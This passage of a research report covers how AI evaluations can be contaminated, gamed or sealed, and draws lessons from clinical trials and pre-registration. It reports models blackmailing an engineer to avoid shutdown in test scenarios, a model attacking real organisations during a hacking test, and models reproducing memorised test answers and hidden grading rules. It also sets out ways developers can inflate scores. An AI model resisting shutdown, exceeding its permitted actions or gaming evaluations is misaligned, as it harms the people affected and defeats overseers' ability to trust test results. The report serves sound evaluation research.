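| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

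ERNIE falls from first place to last when the problems it reproduced are counted as failures. The leak is almost certain, but the 16.6-point drop exaggerates its effect, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has memorised without relying on memory. ERNIE reproduced 158 of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, so its adjusted score could be at most 3.7%. It reached that maximum by solving all six problems it had not reproduced. On GSM8k it solved about 92% of the problems it had reproduced and roughly 86% of the rest. Some of the problems it did not reproduce may also have leaked, so the true inflation could be anywhere from almost nothing to the full 16.6 points.

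The evidence on finished assistants is less complete. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems that OpenAI curated in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. In some cases, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem statement. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had the official fixes and could have revealed them, so OpenAI had another model check for that. OpenAI published examples but no leak rate, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

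One of the problems accidentally revealed a leak because its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem statement didn't ask for. A model working only from the statement should usually have failed, but GPT-5.2 solved the problem, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports something similar for Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. One task is to write a harmony in the style of Bach, and its instructions don't mention vocal ranges. When asked to list the instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden grading program checks. While solving 63 tasks normally, it mentioned apparent hidden rules in nine of them, compared with one for its predecessor. An automatic judge made those counts, so some may be wrong. But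 an earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker found that K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as good guessing.

Researchers have also looked for training on tasks that resemble test tasks by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of this drop could be because the changed tasks are harder, a problem Recht and colleagues also ran into.

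### Training on cases like a safety test

All of these tests measure ability, and nobody defends training on such tests. But when a model fails a safety test, the developer is supposed to train it to do better, and the obvious training material is more cases like the ones it failed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that built on an earlier study, which had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The model had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the original dilemmas, so it couldn't have learned them during that training.

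Across three such tests, the misbehaviour rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also gave ethical reasons for resisting, it fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data, to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, even though the problem would count as almost solved by the usual standards of a system card. They call the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

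A different dataset, in which the user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, worked better. It looks much less like the test, but training on it produced the same low rate with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did best on the separate audit's overall measure of misbehaviour.

Anthropic's released models show the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

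A text search of the training data would have found no leak here, since Anthropic had copied none of the test. The separate audit revealed the problem because its cases were unlike those the team had trained the model on. Similarly, SecureBio retested GPT-6.2 Astra on the same benchmark that had exposed the failed refusals, so the retest can't show whether OpenAI's fix also works on other kinds of requests. To test that, an evaluator needs a second set of cases that the developer doesn't know about.

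### Running a sealed set

The people who write test cases can leak them or have reasons to favour a particular developer. Scale AI runs private leaderboards called SEAL, but it also sells training data to AI developers. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that the tests and the training data may share patterns, which would give Scale's clients an advantage even if no test case leaked.

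Whoever holds the test set has to decide how much to make public. *M-GATE* (2026), a language and translation benchmark, has a public leaderboard but keeps its test cases private and publishes only examples that it doesn't use for scoring. The holder also has to limit how often each developer can take the test. SEAL blocks models whose developers may have seen the prompts in earlier runs.

The holder should eventually retire the cases. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose PeerBench, which replaces a fixed fraction of its questions every round. It can publish the retired questions for research but never uses them for a new score. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it. Setting a rule like this in advance stops the holder from retiring a set because it dislikes a result.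 *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes that a recent publication date isn't enough to make a new question clean, since it can closely resemble an old one that the model has seen.

Sealing a safety test has a drawback that sealing a maths test doesn't. If the evaluator reports only that the model failed 4% of cases, the developer doesn't know what to fix, but if the evaluator hands over the failed cases, the developer can train on them and they are no longer sealed. A sensible compromise is to split the set at random before the test, give the developer the failures from one half, and use the other half for the retest.

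### What repeated queries give away

Each announced score reveals a little about the correct answers, even if the test set itself stays secret. Suppose a sealed set has 500 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 100 sets of random answers. About half of them will score 50% or better. The developer keeps those and, for each question, takes the majority answer among them. Each of the kept sets is, on average, right slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The combined answers will score about 60% on the sealed set but only 50% on new questions.

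*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes this attack and shows that the false gain can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of questions, so four times as many submissions can double the gain. A developer can unintentionally produce a smaller false gain by keeping whichever training changes happen to raise the score on the sealed test.

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old best. Most submissions then reveal almost nothing, and each lucky record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. With a suitable margin, the error is at most of the order of

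(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, even thousands of extra submissions add little. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden answers, an ordinary leaderboard soon showed badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning contest, the two methods gave nearly the same ranking because the contestants had barely overfitted.

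The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published in the journal Science in 2015, needs an open set as well as a sealed one. The evaluator scores the model on both. If the two scores roughly agree, the evaluator reports only the open-set score, which the developer could have worked out itself. If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator reveals the sealed score with random noise added. Unless the developer has overfitted the open set, it therefore learns very little about the sealed one. The evaluator stops using the sealed set after revealing a fixed number of these noisy scores.

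These methods work less well when a test reports many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that score several criteria and let users weight them as they like. A model that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions count as records and reveal information about the test set. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log *k*, the test set has to grow with √*k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

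They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule for choosing which of two existing models would answer each prompt. One version of the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. The other revealed the task-by-task scores of any submission that no earlier one had beaten or matched on every task. With overall scores only, the attacker's final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. With task-by-task scores, this happened in 95.2%.

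The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than any evaluator should allow. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem. The decade of work on ImageNet suggests this can be rare, but safety suites are often much smaller than ImageNet, and system cards usually break results down by type of harm. An evaluator who wants to reuse a sealed set should send the developer only an overall pass or fail result during development and save the breakdown for the final report.

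### Four tests with hidden parts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run face recognition tests for many years. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test. It publishes its protocols, error rates and analyses of demographic bias. Truong and colleagues regard this as the gold standard for face recognition. It works mainly because NIST receives the software and runs the test itself, whereas testing most leading AI models requires sending the test to the developer.

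CASP, a protein-structure contest held every two years, tests teams on answers that aren't public yet, so nobody can train on them. Its organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have worked out, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams receive only the sequence of each protein's building blocks and have to predict its shape, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results. OpenAI's Bio-Probe suite also relies on answers that aren't public yet. This method suits tests of predictions about nature but not tests of refusals, because laboratory results can't settle whether a model should have answered a request.

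AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has practice prompts for developers and hidden prompts for the official grade. If a model does much better on the practice prompts, its developer has probably tuned it to them. This check can't detect the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found, because training on one kind of prompt would raise both scores.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which were kept secret from the public. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. According to Epoch, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on it, but outsiders can't check. Rival companies didn't have the same access.

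| Test | Who holds the hidden part | What developers can see before the test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | NIST | Protocols | Developers have to hand over their software |
| CASP | Laboratories and organisers | Protein sequences, without the structures | Works only where nature supplies the answer |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | Practice prompts | Training on similar prompts raises both scores |
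| FrontierMath | Epoch AI and OpenAI | OpenAI: most problems and solutions | One developer held most of the test |

### Can anyone check a secret test?

Truong and colleagues want the content of benchmarks to be private and their design to be public. The content is the questions, answers, scoring rule and method of combining scores. The design is an account of what the test is meant to measure, with evidence that it does. They take this approach from the SAT, the American college admissions exam, whose owner guards the questions but publishes studies of how well scores predict university grades.

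An obvious objection to secret tests is that they may be bad without anyone noticing. SWE-bench Verified shows how easily this can happen. Three software engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI published it. At least six engineers later re-examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was flawed. Anyone could have found these flaws because the benchmark was public, whereas only the holder of a sealed set could find flaws in it.

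PeerBench offers a partial solution. Before the test, the test writers publish a hash of each case, a short code computed from its text. Changing even one letter would change the code, so a swapped case would no longer match. After the test, the organisers reveal a random sample of cases, and outsiders check them against the codes and look for mistakes. If 5% of the cases are faulty, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty case. Each check shrinks the set, because the organisers have to retire the cases they reveal.

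Hashes can prove that the test cases didn't change, but not that they measure anything useful. Showing that takes something like the SAT's validity studies. A safety evaluator could publish how well its past scores predicted failures after release, without revealing any cases.

Truong and colleagues go too far in counting the scoring rule as private content. They have a reason to do so, since companies can tune their models to a known rule, as they did on Chatbot Arena. But a reader can't interpret a safety score without knowing how strict the grading was, so the evaluator should at least publish the rule with the results.

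The harder problem is that a developer may need only a test's public design to get a good result. Bucknall and colleagues note that Volkswagen installed software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. The test procedure was public, and the software matched it precisely. Likewise, Anthropic didn't need to copy any test cases to bring its models' blackmail rate close to zero, because it knew what kind of scenario the test used. An evaluator can publish the aim of a test, such as measuring whether a model will deceive its operator, and still keep the types of scenario secret until it retires them.

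### Hiding the model and the test from each other

An evaluator who wants to keep its cases secret may need access to things the developer wants to keep secret, such as the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The developer wants to know that the evaluator isn't misusing this access, and the easiest way to find out is to watch the test. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other has reason to withhold.

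At present the developer usually decides how a test is run, because it hosts the model and can refuse the test. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set because they didn't want to send their fully private one through the company's interface. Some testers of Claude Fable 5 held back their private prompts for the same reason.

A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the test, much as NIST does. This needs no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary with very valuable secrets.

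Cryptography might replace some of that trust. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced a particular score without revealing the model. But the designs that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed protect only the developer, since they assume the developer can see the whole test. In 2025 the researchers knew of no work that could give evaluators a cryptographic guarantee against logging.

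A secure enclave can keep the model hidden from the evaluator and the test cases hidden from the developer. It is a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read them. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program to run the test. The chip produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check that it is the right one. The developer then sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the cases, both encrypted. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the results that both sides agreed to release.

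Bucknall and colleagues describe an early demonstration that could run only benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. Testing in an enclave also doesn't prove that users will get the same model, unless the developer can show that the released version matches the tested one. Every score that leaves the enclave reveals a little about the test cases, so the limits on repeated queries apply here too.

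In safety work, evaluators often find broken test cases and grading errors by reading what the model wrote. They can't do that if the enclave releases only a score. If it also releases the transcripts, a developer who sees them can work out much of the test.

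## Plans fixed in advance, in clinical trials and in AI evaluation

Sealing a test set stops a developer from preparing for particular cases, but the developer can still run several tests and publish the best result, or decide after seeing the scores which test to treat as the important one. Medicine has had this problem for much longer. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and one bad result can mean losing a drug they have spent years developing. Since the 1940s, researchers and regulators have added safeguards that limit what a sponsor can choose once it knows the results or can guess them.

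### Concealed allocation, blinding and registration

People often confuse these three safeguards, but each stops a different kind of selection.

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo, and a random list determines who gets the drug. Under concealed allocation, the doctor who enrols patients can't find out which treatment is next on the list. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* describes how Britain's 1948 streptomycin trial did this with sealed envelopes that showed only the hospital's name and a number. Without concealment, a doctor who knows that the next patient will get the new drug can describe the trial more warmly to a fairly healthy patient, or put off asking a very sick one. The patients who would have done best anyway then end up in the drug group, even though the list is random.

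Blinding keeps patients, doctors or the people who assess the outcome from knowing which treatment each patient received. A patient who knows she got the real drug may report feeling better, and an assessor who knows she got it may see an improvement in a doubtful case. A trial can have concealed allocation without blinding. In a trial of two operations, the envelope containing a patient's assignment can stay sealed until the patient has enrolled, but the surgeon then has to know which operation to perform.

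To register a trial, the sponsor records it in a dated register before it starts, including which outcomes it will measure and which one is primary. The sponsor then can't measure twenty outcomes and present the luckiest as the purpose of the trial without leaving evidence. Registration also makes it harder to hide a whole trial. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called this the file drawer problem in 1979. In his worst case, journals were filled with the 5% of studies that found an effect by luck, while the other 95% sat in file drawers (Sparks, 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

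### Poor concealment and larger effects

In *Empirical evidence of bias* (1995), Schulz and colleagues measured how much concealment matters. They took 250 trials in pregnancy and childbirth from 33 meta-analyses, each of which pooled several trials of the same treatment. They graded how well each trial had concealed its allocation and compared their odds ratios. An odds ratio divides the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment by the odds without it, so a ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

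Trials with inadequate concealment exaggerated the odds ratio by 41% compared with trials that had adequate concealment, and trials that didn't describe their concealment clearly exaggerated it by 30%. Trials without double-blinding exaggerated it by 17%.

For example, if a treatment is useless and 20% of untreated patients suffer a bad outcome, a well-run trial would find that outcome in about 20% of each group. If poor concealment lowered the odds ratio by 41%, from 1 to 0.59, the trial would find it in about 13% of the treated group, and the treatment would seem to prevent more than a third of the bad outcomes.

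This is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned trials to be badly run. Careless researchers may conceal treatment assignments badly and also exaggerate effects in other ways. Schulz and colleagues adjusted for the other faults they had graded, but couldn't adjust for faults that the trial reports didn't reveal.

Wood, Egger and colleagues (2008) later made a similar comparison with 804 trials in *Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials* and found a smaller average exaggeration, 17%. *Assessing the risk of bias in randomized controlled trials*, a review of dentistry trials that summarises their results, gives the figure as 9% for objective outcomes and 31% for subjective ones. It makes sense that a biased trial can exaggerate more when someone has to judge the outcome.

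How a trial produces its random list seems to matter less. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* puts the average exaggeration from a poor or unclear method at 7%. *In search of justification for the unpredictability paradox* reports that six of seven reviews found no statistically significant difference between randomised and non-randomised trials.

### Antidepressant trials as filed and as published

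A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it plans to use to support its application. In the protocol, the company must specify in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. It later reports the results of those analyses and gives the raw data to the FDA's statisticians, who run their own analyses.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared these files with the medical journals. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), but 48 of the 51 published trials appeared positive in the journals (94%).

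The published record differed from the files for two reasons. Turner and colleagues found no publication for 23 trials, and the FDA had judged only one of those positive. Another 11 trials appeared in journals as positive although the FDA had judged them negative or questionable. All 11 had failed on their registered primary outcome. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and the other two gave more prominence to an outcome with a better result.

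Unpublished trials and misreported results inflated the share of positive trials about equally. If the journals had reported all 51 published trials as the FDA judged them, 37 (73%) would have been positive. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore raised the share from 51% to 73%, and misreporting raised it from 73% to 94%. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, but the published effect was 32% larger than the effect across all the trials.

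This comparison is stronger evidence than the studies of concealment because Turner and colleagues could check the same trials in two places instead of inferring bias from a correlation. They couldn't tell whether the companies had held the missing trials back or the journals had rejected them.

All 74 trials were in the FDA's register, which protected the FDA's decisions but not the doctors who read only the journals. Anyone else who wanted the FDA's reviews of some of the older drugs had to request them under the Freedom of Information Act. An AI developer that files its plan only in its own records would leave outsiders in much the same position as those doctors.

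### Before and after public registration

The US government opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

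One would expect roughly this drop if earlier researchers had often picked their primary outcome after seeing the data. But registration was not the only difference between the two periods Kaplan and Irvin compared. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may already have found the treatments that work best. Registration could explain most of the drop or only a small part of it.

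Registration also works only if someone compares the plan with the report. In late 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford started a project called COMPare to do this for every new trial in five leading medical journals. In six weeks they checked 67 trials. On average, researchers correctly reported 76% of a trial's planned primary outcomes and 55% of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying they were new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

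Some of those discrepancies may have been innocent, for example if the researchers were saving an outcome for a second paper. But all five journals had endorsed guidelines under which authors should report planned outcomes and explain any changes. The journals' editors and reviewers had let the discrepancies through, and the register allowed the team to find them.

### What corresponds to each safeguard in an AI test

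| Safeguard in a trial | Selection or bias it limits | Counterpart in an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed allocation | Steering healthier patients into one group | A neutral draw of cases that the developer can't predict |
| Blinded assessors | Judging the favoured treatment generously | Graders who don't know which model answered |
| Blinded patients | Reacting to the treatment they think they got | A model that can't tell it is in a test |
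| Registration | Choosing trials or outcomes after seeing the results | A dated public plan with the cases, model version, scoring and pass mark |

An AI test seldom needs to divide its cases into groups, because every model can answer every case. But the developer must not know in advance which cases will come up. A developer that already knows how its model does on each case in a pool can pick the ones the model passes, as a doctor might pick the healthier patients. To prevent this, the developer could publish a numbered pool of 10,000 cases and let the next draw of a public lottery determine which 500 it uses. That makes the draw fair, though the pool may still leave out the hardest cases.

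Blinding the graders takes little work. Someone removes the model's name and other identifying marks from each answer before the grader sees it. A person or model that knows a company's style well may still guess where an answer came from. Judging by clinical trials, blinding probably matters most where grading takes judgement, which includes most tests of harmful answers. It adds nothing when a program checks a multiple-choice answer against a key.

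Blinding the model is the hardest of the four. Drug researchers can give every participant identical-looking capsules, but AI testers have no equally reliable way to keep a model from recognizing that it is being tested.

### A test the developer has already run

Registration fits AI testing least well, because a developer can run a test privately before registering it. The trials Kaplan and Irvin studied each cost more than $500,000 a year. A company couldn't run one in secret, look at the result and then register a second as if it were the first, because the process would take years, and hundreds of patients and doctors would know about it. A safety suite may take an afternoon, and even on UK AISI's hardest hacking range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Testing also leaves a model unchanged unless the developer trains on the test, so the developer can test the same snapshot again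 as if for the first time.

The developer whose four suites gave failure rates of 1%, 2%, 1% and 16% could run all four privately, register a plan for the first three, run those again and publish all three results. The report would match the plan exactly, so a team like Goldacre's would find nothing wrong, and readers would trust the 1.3% average more because of the registration.

The date on a plan proves that the plan existed by that day, but readers also need a reason to believe that the results didn't exist yet. An outside evaluator can easily provide one. If SecureBio had registered a plan the day before it got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, it couldn't have tried the plan on that model beforehand. It could have tried the plan on older models, but that is a sensible way to find faults in a test.

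A developer always has access to its own model, so it needs another way to prove that it fixed its plan before seeing results. It could register the plan before training ends, when the final snapshot doesn't exist yet, though it could still try out its tests on earlier snapshots. An embedded evaluator could search the company's logs for unregistered evaluation runs. A developer can also register a prediction about something that hasn't happened yet, as OpenAI has done with forecasts of how its models will behave after release.

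### The steps of PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a general six-phase procedure for registering AI evaluations. The evaluators first write down why they are running the test and what would count as success. They then choose their methods and decide how they will analyse the data. In the third phase they turn this into a project plan and submit it to a repository that records the date. They collect the data only after submitting the plan, starting with a pilot to find faults, and then analyse it. In the last phase they draw their conclusions and file a final report next to the original plan, explaining every departure from it.

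The protocol separates tests that a team uses to check progress during development from tests that it saves for the final model. A developer that registered this split couldn't later reclassify a bad final result as a development result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra similarly separates suites that count towards the risk rating from suites that are only informational, but readers have no dated plan to check that split against.

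Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a team could run a study first and register it afterwards, which they call covert "post-registration". They think public registration discourages this because reviewers may ask for changes to the plan. That is a good defence in medicine or psychology, where a researcher who has already collected the data can't measure something else, but an AI developer can make the change and rerun the test the same day.

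The protocol allows plans to be registered privately or with a review board, which makes sense for a test with dangerous content. A board could keep a copy of the original plan, as the FDA did in the antidepressant trials. This would help readers as long as the board also told the public when a report departed from its plan.

It is too early to say how well PREP-Eval works. The paper demonstrates the protocol on five existing studies rewritten in the new format and one hypothetical example, none of which shows whether it reduces selective reporting. The paper also says that the protocol suits neither very short timelines nor purely exploratory work. Outside evaluators often have only a few days with a model, so they would have to write most of the plan before it arrived, which would also make their registration more credible.

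### A registered study of scaffolds

One large AI safety study shows what registering a plan can do and how hard the plan is to follow. Most safety benchmarks send each question straight to the model, but companies often put models inside a scaffold, software that lets the model use tools, check its own answers or split a task into parts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolds change safety scores. It first appeared in March 2026, and Gringras revised it in October.

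Before collecting the data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the scoring rules, the main statistical analysis and a rule that differences within two percentage points would count as negligible. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered 2,617 questions on social bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered every question directly and through each of three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

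| How the model answered | Safe answers, all benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Directly | 75.9% |
| Reasoning in steps, with simple tools | 75.1% |
| With a second call to the same model as critic | 75.0% |
| "Map-reduce": split into sub-questions, then combined | 68.6% |

Gringras's decision to fix the margin in advance was important because, with so many answers, even drops of less than one point were statistically significant. A researcher free to choose a criterion after seeing the results could have reported that all three scaffolds make models less safe, or that two of them make no practical difference. Gringras reported both that the drops were statistically significant and that two of them were negligible.

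One of Gringras's registered predictions was that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but map-reduce lowered the score from 83.5% to 64.2%. This seems to be partly because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. When Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on truthfulness and bias, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth recovered nothing.

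This led to a second experiment, in which five models answered matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 42.1% of the time with multiple choice and 75.0% of the time with open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1% and 60.0%, so it came first with multiple choice, while Opus came first with open-ended questions. Gringras graded the two formats differently, which may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, a developer that wanted to come first could run both formats and publish the better result, unless a plan had already specified the format.

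The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in the main study's outcomes, about 33 times as much as the choice of scaffold, partly because each benchmark defines a safe answer differently. Even so, whoever picks the benchmarks has far more influence on a model's average score than whoever picks the scaffold.

Gringras also used blinding. A program removed traces of the scaffold and the model's identity from the answers before another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged them. Gemini needed to judge only 19% of the answers, since a program scored the rest against an answer key. Opus 4.6 regraded a sample and agreed with Gemini on 94.7% of the labels, or 95.4% when Opus's own answers were excluded. Neither figure suggests that a judge strongly favoured its own company's model, although the two judges could share other biases.

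### Where the study departed from its plan

Gringras lists nine departures from the study's registered plan. Later work corrected four of them. The other five include an extra model, a different statistical method and an output limit that a configuration error set too low.

A bigger change was to the sycophancy questions. The registered ones turned out to test what models know about AI, which has little to do with sycophancy. Gringras kept them as a control and registered a new set in an addendum after some data collection had begun, so a strict reader should give the sycophancy results less weight. The main finding on map-reduce doesn't depend on those results. Map-reduce lowered safety in all 18 of Gringras's reruns of the analysis, including some that left out the sycophancy questions.

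The most instructive departure from the plan was in how refusals were graded. The plan was to have a language model judge them, but an earlier version of the paper used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. When Gringras returned to the registered method, four of five exploratory findings changed substantially. One result for DeepSeek went from −14.2 points to +3.6. Without a plan, readers could not have known which method Gringras originally meant to use, and a less scrupulous researcher could have kept the one with the more striking results.

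Registration doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes. In a registered exploratory side experiment, a faulty program read the word "I" at the start of an answer as a choice of option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two scaffolds, which shrank to 15 points after the fix. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers. Without that check, a report that faithfully followed the plan would have given the wrong gap.

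The study also has an unusual conflict of interest, because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study. When Opus is excluded from the results, the drop from map-reduce is 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the finding holds, but a replication using software built with a different model would be more convincing.

### Evaluation Cards and the file drawer

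Gringras calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". If it became common, readers would need a convenient way to compare plans with results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public tool that provides part of this by putting about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models into one format.

Reuel and colleagues' reporting framework has a place for design preregistration and for decisions about the protocol before a run, but the cards mostly omit these. The researchers fill in the cards automatically from published sources, because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must complete by hand. Plans, pilot runs and changes during a run seldom appear in those sources, so recording them is left to separate registration systems.

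This is a sensible way to get a tool into use, but if a developer runs four suites and publishes three, the software has nothing to collect from the fourth. A card could address this by linking to the registered plan and stating how many suites the developer planned, ran and published. The developer would have to supply the number it ran, and someone with access to its logs would have to check it.

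The tool does show how rarely anyone can check a published score against another source. For 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Differences in setup could explain many of these discrepancies, but 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them.

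### Committing to a plan with a hash

A developer can fix its plan before showing it to anyone by publishing a hash of the plan, as PeerBench does for individual test cases. It may want to do this if, for example, the plan describes a sealed set. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code and is designed to make it infeasible to find two files with the same code.

Suppose the plan is: "Run suite B once on the release snapshot, with 500 cases. The model passes if at most 10 fail." The developer publishes the plan's SHA-256 code on November 1, then runs the test and publishes the plan itself on November 17. Anyone can compute the code from the published plan and compare it with the earlier one. If the model failed 13 cases and the developer raised the limit from 10 to 15, the codes would no longer match.

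Because the plan is so short, an outsider could guess its wording, compute the code for every pass mark from 0 to 500, and see which one matched. The computation would take well under a second. The developer should therefore add a long random string to the file before computing the code, and publish the string along with the plan.

A dishonest developer can get around all this by committing to many plans. It writes twenty, each naming a different suite as the one that counts, and publishes their codes in places where nobody will connect them. Then it runs all twenty suites. If an unsafe model has an independent 5% chance of passing each suite, it has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The developer reveals the plan for a suite the model passed, with its genuine and correctly dated code, and never mentions the other nineteen. If each plan also picks one of two graders and one of two ways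 to count refusals, the developer needs eighty codes to cover every combination, which take almost no effort to produce.

The remedy is to let readers count the codes. Each developer would publish its codes in one public register under its own name, and readers would ignore codes published anywhere else. The developer would have to reveal every plan by a fixed date, and readers would treat an unrevealed plan as a failed test. More simply, the developer could publish a single code for each release, computed from the full list of planned tests. Neither version helps if the developer ran the tests before it published the code.

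### Room for discovery

One objection to fixed plans is that they get in the way of discovery. Some of the most important results in AI safety came from tests designed to measure something else. UK AISI was measuring hacking skill when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real organisations, an outcome that no plan for that test would have listed. A red team also couldn't do its job if it had to register its inputs in advance.

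Carro and colleagues reply that evaluators who register a plan may still explore as much as they like, provided they say which analyses they planned and which they thought of later. Gringras did this with the comparison of question formats. Gringras fixed the design before running the experiment but still labelled it exploratory, because the idea came from the main results.

The label helps readers judge how much of a result may be due to luck. If a team looks at its data in fifty ways and reports a surprising pattern, the pattern may be real, but the team should test it again on new cases with a registered plan. Gringras meant to do that in a follow-up on how review instructions affect the scores. The plan called for new questions, but all 600 questions used were also in the main study, and Gringras didn't run the registered statistical tests. Gringras acknowledges this in the paper and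 calls the results descriptive.

One confirmed case is enough to show that a surprise like the Mythos 5 attacks can happen, so a second test isn't needed. Registering the test plan in advance matters much more for claims about rates, comparisons between models, and results that show no problems.

Requiring developers to explain deviations from their plans may be too weak a rule. The medical journals in the COMPare project had much the same rule, and authors often ignored it. If a developer published its plan in a standard format, outsiders could at least check every system card against it quickly.

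Red teams can't list their inputs in advance, but they can register the number of testers, the hours, the harms in scope, the level of access and what will count as a successful attack. If a developer then reported no successful attacks after giving its experts four hours and a single topic, readers could see how narrow the search was.

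## What forecast verification teaches about picking and scoring cases

A team can register a plan, follow it exactly and still use a score that makes a poor result look good. Meteorologists have dealt with this problem since the 1880s in forecast verification, the practice of checking forecasts against what happened.

### Finley's tornadoes

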